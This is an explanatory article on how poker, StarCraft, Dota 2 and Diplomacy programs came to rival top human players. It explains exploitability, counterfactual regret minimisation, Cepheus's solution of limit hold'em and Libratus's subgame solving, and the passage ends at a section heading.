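# How AI passed, or failed to pass, the best human players at poker, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

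## What would it mean for a program to pass the best human players?

Texas hold'em poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy are games of imperfect information, in which players have to act without knowing everything relevant to their decision. Chess and Go are games of perfect information because both players see the whole board, so bluffing and concealment were less of a problem for the programs that beat the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue won a chess match against Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

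Between 2015 and 2022, programs reached or passed strong human play in poker, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy. The University of Alberta's Cepheus came so close to perfect play at the smallest form of hold'em that its makers declared the game essentially solved. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists at a much larger two-player form in 2017, and Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Also in 2019, OpenAI Five defeated the Dota 2 world champions, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II. Meta's Cicero achieved strong results in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. Several of these results have been called "superhuman", but the word has been used in different senses.

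### The four games

Texas hold'em is a betting game for two or more players, who try to win each other's chips. Each player gets two cards that nobody else sees. Five public cards then appear in stages (three, one, one), with a round of betting before the first stage and after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise (increase it). If at least two players stay in to the end, the player who can make the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the public five wins the pot. Two forced bets, the big blind and a small blind of half its size, go into the pot before anyone acts.

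Heads-up poker is poker between two players. In limit poker, the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three choices. In no-limit poker, a player may bet any amount up to all their chips, so a single situation can offer thousands of choices. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, give about 10¹⁴ decision points for heads-up limit hold'em and more than 10¹⁶⁰ for the no-limit version played in an annual competition between programs.

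Luck decides most single hands of poker, so players judge skill by winnings over many thousands of hands. Researchers measure these winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). In two-player (heads-up) poker, someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, the average of the two blinds. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) cites about 50 mbb/hand as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent. Poker has no single official ranking, so career winnings often serve as one. Every professional in the Pluribus matches had won more than $1 million, according to Facebook AI (2019).

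StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so players act simultaneously instead of taking turns. In standard competitive play, two opponents each start with a small base, gather resources, construct buildings, research technology and command armies of up to hundreds of units. A player wins by destroying the other's buildings or forcing a surrender. A "fog of war" hides every part of the map that a player's own units cannot see, so players must scout to learn what the opponent is building. Most games end within half an hour but involve many decisions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of 36,000 steps for a game of StarCraft, against about 200 for Go. The online ladder, Battle.net, gives each player a matchmaking rating (MMR) and sorts players into leagues, with Grandmaster at the top. Professionals also play in a tournament circuit with separate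 standings.

In Dota 2, two teams of five play against each other. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and the team that destroys the main building in the enemy base wins. Here too, a team sees only the area near its own units and buildings. A match often lasts more than half an hour. Ordinary players have a matchmaking rating, while a professional team's standing depends on its tournament results, above all at The International, the yearly world championship.

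Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each running a European power in the years before the First World War. They move armies and fleets to capture supply centres, and whoever controls a majority of the centres wins, though the survivors may also agree on a draw. Everyone can see the whole board, but the other players' conversations are private, and their orders stay hidden until all seven commit their moves at the same moment after each round of negotiation. Promises aren't binding, but a unit can support another player's attack, so a player without allies makes little progress. Players call this version full-press Diplomacy and the version without messages no-press. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that 40 games in the online league Cicero entered took 72 hours of play, a little under two hours each. They also used past games on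 the site webDiplomacy to compute Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess.

### Why hidden information changes the problem

A small betting game shows the difficulty. There are 100 chips in the pot and one round left. Half the time Anna holds a hand that is sure to win, and half the time a worthless one. Ben's hand beats the worthless hand and loses to the strong one. Anna can bet 100 chips or check (bet nothing), and if she bets, Ben can call or fold. Anna always bets her strong hands. How often should she bet the worthless ones?

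The answer depends on how Ben plays, and Ben's best reply depends on how Anna plays. The table shows the average number of chips Anna takes from the hand, counting from this point on.

| Anna bets her worthless hands | Ben always folds | Ben calls half the time | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Half the time | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Always | 100 | 75 | 50 |

If Anna never bluffs at poker, Ben learns to fold whenever she bets, and her strong hands win only what was already in the pot. If she always bluffs, he calls every time and she loses a lot of money on her bad hands. Brown and Sandholm make the general point in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action depends on the probability with which a player takes it. This isn't true of chess, where a strong move stays strong however often a player makes it.

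The parts of such a game also can't be solved separately. Anna's bluffing rate is correct only if she holds a strong hand exactly half the time, and in real poker that proportion depends on which hands she chose to play in earlier rounds. A poker program that analyzes the last round on its own can therefore play it badly, whereas a chess program can work out an endgame without considering the opening.

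The middle row and middle column of the table form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. If Anna bluffs with half her worthless hands, she wins 75 chips on average whatever Ben does, and if Ben calls half the time, she can't win more than that. So the value of this game is 75. A strategy's exploitability is how far it falls short of that value against the opponent who plays best against it. Never bluffing wins only 50 chips if Ben always folds, so its exploitability is 25 chips a hand, the same as for always bluffing. Bluffing half the time has an exploitability of zero.

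In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent, provided the two swap seats. This guarantee does not hold in games with three or more players, such as six-player poker and Diplomacy. Facebook AI illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which players each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, and players who each work out a different one can end up side by side.

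### How a program finds a strategy

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score such as a win or a loss, and shifts towards the actions that led to better scores. In self-play, its opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, so it needs no human teacher. Suppose two copies play as Anna and Ben. If Anna's copy never bluffs, Ben's copy learns to fold more often. Bluffing then becomes profitable, so Anna's copy bluffs more, and Ben's copy goes back to calling. Strategies can cycle like this forever, but with a suitable learning rule their average over time settles at the equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the leading poker programs, is one such rule.

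Imitation learning starts instead from records of human games and trains the program to predict what a person would have done. The program quickly learns to play sensibly, but it also picks up human habits and mistakes, and prediction alone gives it no way to surpass the players it learned from. Many systems combine the methods. AlphaStar used imitation, reinforcement learning and self-play, according to DeepMind (2019), whereas Pluribus learned from self-play without any human games.

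In two-player zero-sum games, certain self-play algorithms converge, given enough computation, on a strategy that nobody can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't apply to the full game of Diplomacy, which has more than two players. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy without dialogue but did poorly in games with several people, because its play clashed with what human allies expect. They therefore trained Cicero partly on human games and penalised it during self-play for straying too far from human behaviour.

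### Winning a match, topping a ladder, being unbeatable

"Better than humans" can mean that a program beat certain professionals in a match, that it outranks nearly everyone on a public ladder, or that no opponent, however well prepared, would come out ahead against it in the long run. People often shift between these meanings, but the evidence for each is different.

Suppose a program called Heron plays the betting game above and changes seats after every hand. It plays perfectly in Ben's seat, but in Anna's seat it never bluffs. On a public site, most visitors call nearly every bet out of curiosity, so Heron wins close to 100 chips a hand in Anna's seat, where par is 75, and rises to the top of the rankings. Some professionals then play it for an afternoon. They call 60% of its bets because they expect a sensible opponent to bluff sometimes, and Heron averages 80 and wins narrowly. That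 evening one of them reviews the hands, notices that Heron bet only with strong hands, and from the next day folds to every bet. Heron then makes 50 a hand in Anna's seat, 25 below par, for as long as they keep playing. A program that bluffed at the equilibrium rate would average 75 in that seat against visitors and professionals alike, so the professionals couldn't exploit it, but it would rank below Heron on the public site.

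Real programs have behaved much like Heron. Polaris, an Alberta program for heads-up limit hold'em, narrowly won a match against professionals in 2008. Bowling and colleagues later calculated that a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb/hand against it, more than four times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. The gap between match results and exploitability was wider in no-limit poker. Fewer than 24 mbb/hand separated the top three programs of the 2016 annual competition in their matches with one another, but Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three and some older entrants against a simple counter-strategy and found all of them more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Davis (2015) cites extensive evidence that exploitability can correlate poorly with results in one-on-one play. A narrow win over professionals is therefore weak evidence that a program has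 no serious weakness, and opponents may not find a weakness even when analysis shows that one exists.

Ladders provide far more opponents, but most of them are much weaker than the best players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaStar, claims a rating above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Fortune (2019) reported this as an ability to defeat 99.8% of human players, but a rating summarises results against a sample of opponents, and a program can still lose to players rated below it. The figure also leaves one ranked player in 500, including the champions, level with the program or above it. A high win rate can also hide a weakness that opponents can exploit. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its competitive games over four days of public play, yet one team beat it ten times in a row, as Canaan and colleagues note. That streak would be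 almost impossible if every game had carried the same 0.6% chance of defeat, so the team had very probably found a strategy that worked against it.

Showing that nobody can beat a program in the long run requires calculating its exploitability, because match results cover only the opponents a tester has tried. Bowling and colleagues used a human lifetime of play to decide how small the exploitability had to be. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of a single hand of heads-up limit is around 5 big blinds, so the standard deviation of the lifetime average is about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), which is 5 big blinds divided by the square root of 61 million. For 95% confidence that the winnings were more than luck, the player's true edge would have to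 be about 1.64 times that, or roughly 1 mbb/hand. If the program's exploitability is below this level, a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect program.

Nobody has done such a calculation for StarCraft II or Dota 2, and in six-player poker or Diplomacy even a perfect equilibrium strategy would not guarantee against losses. For these games, "superhuman" has to be judged by results against people. Facebook AI defines it as beating human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. A program can meet that standard without playing perfectly, but one good match is not enough.

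Human skill at a game ranges from that of someone who has just learned it to that of the best living player. A weak program plays worse than competent amateurs. An expert program plays as well as strong amateurs or professionals, and a superhuman program is reliably better than the best human players under stated rules. The definition includes the rules because a program that can see more of the map or give commands faster than a person can is in a sense playing a different game.

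Without fixed levels, the same result can be classified in two ways. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) describes AlphaStar's December 2018 victory over Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz as "high professional" play in the text and as "superhuman" in the table of dates. Komincz seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so beating him makes a program expert but doesn't show that it could beat the dozen players who finished above him. Cicero is also an expert, having ranked in the top 10% of league participants who played more than one game. Cepheus, with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand, has the strongest claim to being superhuman, though in the smallest of these games.

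## How did two-player limit poker go from weak programs to a solved game?

As late as 2002, any competent player could beat the best programs at two-player limit hold'em. A program narrowly won a series against professionals in 2008, and in January 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved the game. The big gains came after researchers stopped coding good poker advice into their programs and started computing approximate equilibria.

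### Rules and simulation

Alberta's poker research began in 1992, according to Billings's *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (2006). Its program Loki at first chose bets with a formula its programmers built from expert knowledge. Loki played better-than-average poker on the internet, but every improvement required more hand-written knowledge, and the additions often introduced errors. By 1999 the team had switched to simulation. Loki assigned its opponents plausible cards, played out the rest of the hand many times for each possible action, and chose the action with the best average result.

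Such simulations depend on accurate assumptions about how opponents play, so Poki, Loki's successor, kept statistics on each opponent and adjusted to their habits. Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2002) rated it "reasonably strong" but far from world-class in *The Challenge of Poker*. Poki had a winning record online, mostly against weak players at tables with several people. It played much worse against a single opponent. In tests, it consistently lost more than 800 mbb/hand to an expert, which is more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

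### PsOpti and the first approximate equilibria

*Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (Billings, Burch and colleagues, 2003) introduced PsOpti, a program that did not model its opponents. The team wanted a Nash equilibrium, but the full game has about 10¹⁸ states and their solving method, linear programming, could handle only about 10⁷. They therefore solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, which sorted each player's possible hands into six or seven "buckets" per betting round, mostly by strength. The program played every hand in a bucket the same way. One bucket was reserved for weak hands with a good chance of becoming very strong. The computed strategy bluffed mostly with these hands, as good human players do, although nobody had programmed it to.

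The abstraction had serious flaws. The version called PsOpti1 joined separate solutions for the first betting round and the later ones, and the later solutions treated every hand as equally likely for both players. But a player who has already raised tends to hold a better hand than a random one.

Even so, PsOpti1 won 57 mbb/hand over 46,479 hands against volunteers, most of whom played it on a public website. Its strongest opponent was Gautam Rao, a specialist in games with few players and the biggest all-time winner at the oldest online poker room. Rao's usual aggression failed because PsOpti1 kept calling with mediocre hands, and after 3,700 hands he was about 200 big blinds behind. After studying the program, he played less aggressively and won about 600 big blinds over the next 1,100 hands. He finished ahead by about 48 mbb/hand over 7,030 hands, too little to rule out luck. Billings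 and colleagues estimated that a master who understood the program could eventually win 200 mbb/hand or more from it. PsOpti1 was therefore probably an expert by the standard of strong amateurs, but well below the best professionals.

The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with heads-up limit hold'em as its first event, and dozens of research groups and hobbyists took up the game. That year, Billings wrote that programs had not yet surpassed all human players. Linear programming ran out of memory with only a few buckets of similar hands per round, so computing a more accurate strategy required a different algorithm.

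### Regret matching on rock-paper-scissors

That algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), uses a rule called regret matching at every decision. An action's regret is the total extra payoff a player would have received by always choosing that action instead of following their strategy. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions whose regret is zero or negative. If no action has positive regret, the player picks at random.

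Suppose two copies of a program play rock-paper-scissors for one point a round. Both start with rock, because they would already be at the equilibrium if they chose each move with equal probability. The first round is a tie. Paper would have won a point and scissors would have lost one, so each copy's regrets are 0 for rock, +1 for paper and −1 for scissors. Only paper has positive regret, so both copies play paper in round 2.

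Against paper, rock would have lost a point and scissors would have won one. The regret totals become −1 for rock, +1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so both copies play paper again. After round 3 the totals are −2, +1 and +1. Paper and scissors now have equal regret, so in round 4 each copy plays them half the time. Against that mixture, rock averages 0, paper −0.5 and scissors +0.5. Adding these to the totals gives −2, 0.5 and 1.5, so in round 5 scissors gets three times the probability of paper.

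| Round | Chance of rock / paper / scissors | Total regret after the round | Exploitability of the average strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 / 100% / 0 | −1 / 1 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 / 100% / 0 | −2 / 1 / 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 / 50% / 50% | −2 / 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0 / 25% / 75% | −1.5 / −0.25 / 1.75 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 / 100% | −0.5 / −1.25 / 1.75 | 0.29 |
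| 7 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0.5 / −2.25 / 1.75 | 0.25 |

The strategy for any single round keeps cycling, and rock returns in round 8, but the average over all rounds converges. After seven rounds the average is 14% rock, 39% paper and 46% scissors. The best reply is to always throw scissors, which wins 0.25 points a round. This equals the total regret for scissors, 1.75, divided by seven, because identical copies break even with each other, so the regret for scissors is what always throwing scissors would have won so far. Regret matching keeps total regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the exploitability of the average shrinks towards zero and the average approaches a third of each.

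### From one decision to a whole poker game

A poker strategy needs probabilities for every decision point, meaning every combination of visible cards and past bets that a player can face. The player cannot see the opponent's cards, so one decision point covers many possible situations. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced CFR in 2007 and showed that regret matching can run at each decision point separately. The basic procedure is as follows:

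1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions at every decision point.
2. At each point, calculate what each action would win on average if both players followed their current strategies afterwards. Subtract what the current strategy wins from the same point.
3. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this point if the player tried to reach it. Add the result to the action's regret.
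4. Use regret matching to set new probabilities at every point, then return to step 2.
5. At the end, average the strategies from all iterations, giving more weight at each point to iterations in which the player's own choices were more likely to lead there.

The word "counterfactual" refers to the assumption in step 3 that the player tries to reach the point. Suppose the current strategy always folds a pair of twos at its first decision, so it never reaches a later decision with them. If the weighting included the player's own choices, those later decisions would have a weight of zero and would never improve. CFR leaves those choices out, so it keeps improving the later decisions. If it finds a profitable way to play twos later in the hand, the regret for not calling at the start rises, and the strategy stops folding them.

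Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the individual decision points. They also proved an upper limit on the average regret per iteration that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so four times as many iterations halve the limit. If both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. The proof applies to finite two-player zero-sum games in which players never forget what they have seen or done.

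CFR also needs much less memory than linear programming, because its storage grows in proportion to the number of decision points. Zinkevich and colleagues solved an abstraction of limit hold'em with more than 10¹² states, about 100 times as many as earlier methods could handle. Their strategy was within 2.2 mbb/hand of perfect play in that smaller game. But that result doesn't carry over to real hold'em, where an opponent can exploit differences between hands that the abstraction treats as the same. Alberta's 2007 competition entry, which also used a form of CFR, had an exploitability of 298 mbb/hand in the full game.

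### Polaris against professionals

Alberta's Polaris used strategies from CFR in two public contests. Both used a duplicate format to reduce luck. Two professionals played copies of the program in separate rooms, and the program in the second room got the cards that the professional got in the first. A side had to lead by 25 big blinds to win a match.

In July 2007, Polaris played four matches totaling 4,000 hands against Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. It won one, tied one and lost two. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports that its only win came from a deliberately aggressive strategy that was further from equilibrium than the ones it used in the first and last matches. Laak and Eslami also found that strategy much harder to play against.

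For the 2008 contest, the team gave Polaris five strategies, one close to equilibrium and four that were more aggressive, and a method for switching between them during a match. Polaris played seven specialists in heads-up limit, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals considered the best in the world at the game. Over six matches of the same length, Polaris won three, lost two and tied one. Johanson calls this the first time a program beat professionals in a meaningful poker match.

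None of the ten individual results in the two contests was statistically significant. Johanson later reanalysed the hands with a method that removes much of the luck by considering the other cards Polaris could have held when it made the same bets. In this analysis, Polaris came out ahead in all four 2007 matches and in four of the five 2008 matches for which the necessary records survived. Its lead was statistically significant in three matches each year. Johanson worked on Polaris, but the method uses complete records of both players' cards and is unbiased by design. Polaris was probably a little better than these professionals on the days they played, even in the contest it lost.

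### CFR+ and Cepheus

Until 2011, nobody could calculate the exploitability of a full limit hold'em strategy in a reasonable time. A faster method then let researchers measure how far their programs were from perfect play. The table gives some of Bowling and colleagues' results for Alberta's programs, in mbb/hand. Hyperborean was the university's regular competition entry, and CFR-BR was a research program designed to make the best possible use of an abstraction.

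| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Better abstractions lowered exploitability, but not reliably. Hyperborean 2009 used a much finer abstraction and solved it in fragments, which made it stronger in ordinary play but far weaker against a perfect opponent. Johanson describes three failed attempts to get exploitability close to zero. The first used larger abstractions, which did not reliably help because a strategy can fit the simplified game too closely. The second, CFR-BR, found the least exploitable strategy an abstraction allowed, but its rate of improvement suggested that it would reach 1 mbb/hand only when the abstraction was as large as the real game.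 The third used no abstraction and saved memory by solving the game in pieces, but would have taken too much computation.

The solution came from Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland. His algorithm, CFR+, resets an action's total regret to zero whenever it falls below zero. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the regret for rock falls to −2 under the ordinary rule, and rock doesn't return until round 8. With the reset, the regret becomes positive as soon as rock starts to do well, and both copies play rock again in round 5. In poker, an action that looked bad early on can likewise return as soon as it proves useful.

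Most CFR programs update a random sample of the game in each iteration, while CFR+ updates all of it. The team found that in practice the exploitability of the current strategy also went to zero, so Cepheus used the final strategy and didn't need to store an average. Tammelin devised a compression method that cut storage from hundreds of terabytes to about 11. A cluster of 200 computers completed the calculation in 68.5 days.

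*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proved a regret bound for the new rule, which Johanson says guarantees that CFR+ converges. He adds that the team had not proved that it converges faster than CFR, although it did so in every comparison they ran. The claim that Cepheus solved the game doesn't depend on such a proof, because the team calculated the finished strategy's exploitability directly.

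### What "essentially weakly solved" means

A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value, the result of perfect play by both sides, is known. It is weakly solved when a strategy is also known for each side that guarantees at least this value from the start of the game. Bowling and colleagues called two-player limit hold'em "essentially" weakly solved because Cepheus falls 0.986 mbb/hand short of perfect play, about one cent a hand at a table with a $10 big blind. This is below their limit of roughly 1 mbb/hand, which they based on a lifetime of play. Even someone who used the perfect counter-strategy for that long would have at least a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

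The calculation also settled an old question about the value of position. With perfect play on both sides, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand on average. A perfect strategy can still lose a given session through bad cards, and the solution applies only to the game with two players and fixed bet sizes.

The equilibrium strategy that solves a game profits from some mistakes, but it doesn't look for or exploit an opponent's habits, so it doesn't win as much as possible from weak players. This is why Polaris 2008 lost less than a tenth as much to Cepheus as it would have lost to the best counter-strategy.

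Visitors to a public website played about 3.56 million hands against Cepheus in two years, and Cepheus won 170 mbb/hand. Bowling and colleagues divided the players with at least 500 hands into five groups by skill. They used half of each player's hands for the ranking and the other half to measure results, so that lucky players would not distort the scores. Cepheus won 225 mbb/hand from the weakest group and 87 from the strongest. It comfortably beat even the better visitors, though they were not a sample of professionals.

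A program that adapts to its opponents can win far more from bad players than one that doesn't. In the 2003 tests of PsOpti, Billings and colleagues ran a simple adaptive program called Aadapti against an opponent that raised at every opportunity. Aadapti won 2,615 mbb/hand from it, while PsOpti1 won only 635. But when the two programs played each other, PsOpti1 won by 251 mbb/hand. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson et al., 2007) proposed a compromise, using strategies that exploit a suspected habit but limit how much they can lose if the opponent doesn't have it.

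## How did programs overtake professionals at two-player no-limit poker between 2015 and 2017?

When the Alberta team announced in January 2015 that it had essentially solved limit hold'em, the best professionals could still beat any program at the no-limit version. Four of them beat Carnegie Mellon's Claudico that spring. In January 2017 Libratus, from the same university, beat four specialists by a wider margin. The main change between the two matches was that programs started recomputing their strategy during a hand instead of relying on one prepared in advance.

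The obstacle was the size of the game. In the version researchers use, each player starts every hand with $20,000, the big blind is $100, and players can bet any whole number of dollars. According to Brown and Sandholm, this version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, while limit hold'em has about 10¹³ unique ones. CFR+ solved the limit game by repeatedly updating every decision point, but no computer could visit every point of the no-limit game even once.

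Programs therefore solved a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction. Card abstraction groups similar hands into buckets, as PsOpti did in 2003. Action abstraction leaves out most bet sizes. When an opponent bet an amount that had been left out, programs usually treated it as a nearby size that the abstraction included.

### Claudico and unusual bets

Claudico was an improved version of the program that had won the annual computer competition in 2014. Its makers chose its bet sizes by hand, from a tenth of the pot up to all of a player's chips, and ran a form of CFR on a supercomputer for several months. During play, Claudico computed a new, more detailed strategy for the last betting round.

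From 24 April to 8 May 2015, Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of four specialists at a casino in Pittsburgh: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. Polk had ranked himself, Kim and Li as the top three heads-up players in a published list, and other players' lists also had him first. The match used a duplicate format like the one in the Polaris contests. The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 92 mbb/hand, nearly twice what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. The result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

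In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015), who helped build Claudico, describes what went wrong. He reviewed some of the hands with Polk afterwards. Polk thought that Claudico played best in the last betting round and that its biggest weakness was its handling of unusual bets.

Claudico rounded these bets at random, with a formula. Let *x* be the opponent's bet, and *A* and *B* the nearest smaller and larger bets in the abstraction, all as fractions of the pot. Claudico treated the bet as *A* with probability

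(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

and otherwise as *B*. Suppose there is $200 in the pot, the abstraction includes bets of $100 and $200, and a professional bets $150. Then *A* is 0.5, *x* is 0.75 and *B* is 1, so Claudico treats the bet as $100 about 43% of the time and as $200 the other 57%. If it calls, the pot grows to $500, but Claudico goes on playing a strategy meant for a pot of $400 or $600. Its later bets are fractions of the pot, so the error can grow as the hand continues.

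In one hand, Claudico put in about half its chips before the first public cards appeared, then folded an ace and a four of the same suit. Calling would have been profitable with a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines. But because of earlier rounding, it was playing as if it had contributed about 7,000 chips to the pot instead of nearly 10,000. In another hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. The formula had only about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, but did, and Claudico later folded a strong hand after committing three quarters of its chips. Mistakes this large were rare, but an opponent who knew about the rounding could choose bets that made them more likely.

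Claudico's enormous bluffs had a different flaw. A bluff with a worthless hand works better if the player holds a card that the opponent would need for a very strong hand, but Claudico grouped all its worthless hands together and treated them alike. Its makers removed the largest bets partway through the match, although Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making money with those bets.

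### The Libratus blueprint

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who had both worked on Claudico, built Libratus with three components. Before the match, the first produced a blueprint, their term for a strategy covering the whole game. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that their abstraction reduced the game from 10¹⁶¹ decision points to 10¹².

The abstraction treated every hand separately in the first two betting rounds and included many bet sizes there. It was coarser in the later rounds, sorting 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million buckets and 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million. Two flushes with different top cards could end up in the same bucket, although the difference between them sometimes decides a hand.

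Libratus computed the blueprint by playing simulated hands against itself with a sampling version of CFR. In each hand, one player tried every action and updated its regrets, while the other chose single actions at random from its current strategy. The program also skipped most actions that had built up very negative regret. This made the calculation about three times as fast, so Brown and Sandholm could use a larger abstraction.

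In the first two rounds, Libratus normally followed the blueprint directly and still rounded its opponents' bets to sizes in the blueprint. If the nearest sizes were $100 and $200, it would have treated a $150 bet as one of them. In the last two rounds, it used the blueprint only to estimate how much each hand was worth, and computed its actual strategy during play.

### Solving the rest of a hand during play

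As in Anna and Ben's betting game, a program can't solve the end of a hand in isolation. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains this with a coin game. Anna sees how the coin landed and Ben doesn't. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 for heads and costs her $0.50 for tails, or she can keep it and let Ben guess how it landed. If she keeps it, she wins $1 when he is wrong and loses $1 when he is right.

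Ben should guess heads 25% of the time. Keeping the coin is then worth $0.50 to Anna if it shows heads and −$0.50 if it shows tails. Selling it is worth the same, so she averages zero. If the two sale prices were swapped, Ben should guess heads 75% of the time. He only guesses when Anna hasn't sold the coin, but he needs to know the sale prices to guess well.

Now suppose Ben has a poor blueprint. He guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays Anna $1. Her best reply is to sell heads and keep tails, which earns her $0.50 on average. Ben could try to improve his guessing during play by assuming that Anna has followed her own blueprint so far, but this can make him easier to exploit. If her blueprint has her keep 75% of heads and 50% of tails, then 60% of the coins she keeps are heads, so Ben would always guess heads. If Anna instead sells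 all heads and keeps only tails, her average rises to $0.75.

Researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving, where a subgame is the part of the game that remains. Claudico used it in the last betting round, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

The safe method solves a slightly different game, called an augmented subgame, in which Anna may take an alternative payoff instead of letting Ben guess. This payoff equals what keeping the coin was worth to her under Ben's blueprint, which was nothing for heads and $0.50 for tails. If Ben always guessed heads, Anna would take the alternative payoff with heads and let him guess with tails, winning $1. To prevent this gain, Ben has to guess heads between 50% and 75% of the time. Within that range, Anna can average no more than the $0.50 she made against the blueprint, and if he guesses heads half the time, she can average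 only $0.25.

Brown and Sandholm found that this rule was stricter than necessary. Anna gives up $0.50 by keeping a coin that landed heads, because she could have sold it. Ben can therefore let heads become worth up to $0.50 in the guessing game without giving her a reason to keep it. If he raises the alternative payoff for heads by that amount, he can guess heads as little as 25% of the time, which is the perfect strategy. The same applies in poker to the worst starting hand, a two and a seven of different suits. A good player folds it at once, so a program has little need to defend against it in a later round.

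In the poker version, the opponent receives a random hand and either plays on in a new, more detailed subgame without card buckets or takes the blueprint's estimate of what that hand was worth. Because these values are only estimates, the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint. But Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, the new strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy the program could reach by changing only its play in subgames. Libratus used an unsafe method for its first calculation in the third round, because such methods often work well in practice and need less preparation, and used the safe method for all later ones.

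If a professional bet $150 in the last two rounds and the abstraction included only $100 and $200, Libratus added the bet to the game and solved a new subgame with the correct pot, instead of rounding the bet. For each hand the opponent might hold, the alternative payoff was the value of the best action already in the abstraction. As long as the estimates were accurate, the opponent therefore gained nothing by choosing $150 over $100 or $200. Libratus repeated the process after every further bet, so Brown and Sandholm call it nested subgame solving. Libratus also scaled its own bets up or down by up to 8% from hand to hand, which made it harder for opponents to prepare.

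Nobody could calculate the exploitability of a strategy for the full no-limit game, so Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on smaller versions of hold'em. In one experiment, both players had only two bet sizes, and the program recomputed its strategy once, when it reached the last round. The table gives the exploitability in mbb/hand.

| Game | Blueprint only | Unsafe subgame solving | Safe subgame solving |
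|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round game | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round game | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three-round game | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

The unsafe method did best in the small two-round game, but in the large one it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. The safe method reduced exploitability by more than a factor of four in all three games.

A second experiment tested responses to unusual bets. One player could bet 50%, 75% or 100% of the pot, while the other's strategy covered only 50% and 100%, the same gap as in the $150 bet example. Neither player used card buckets, so these could not affect the result. With Claudico's rounding formula, the second player's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand. Nested safe subgame solving reduced it to 119. The nested unsafe method reduced it to 148, so nearly all of the improvement came from computing a response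 to the actual bet rather than from the safety condition.

### Repairs overnight

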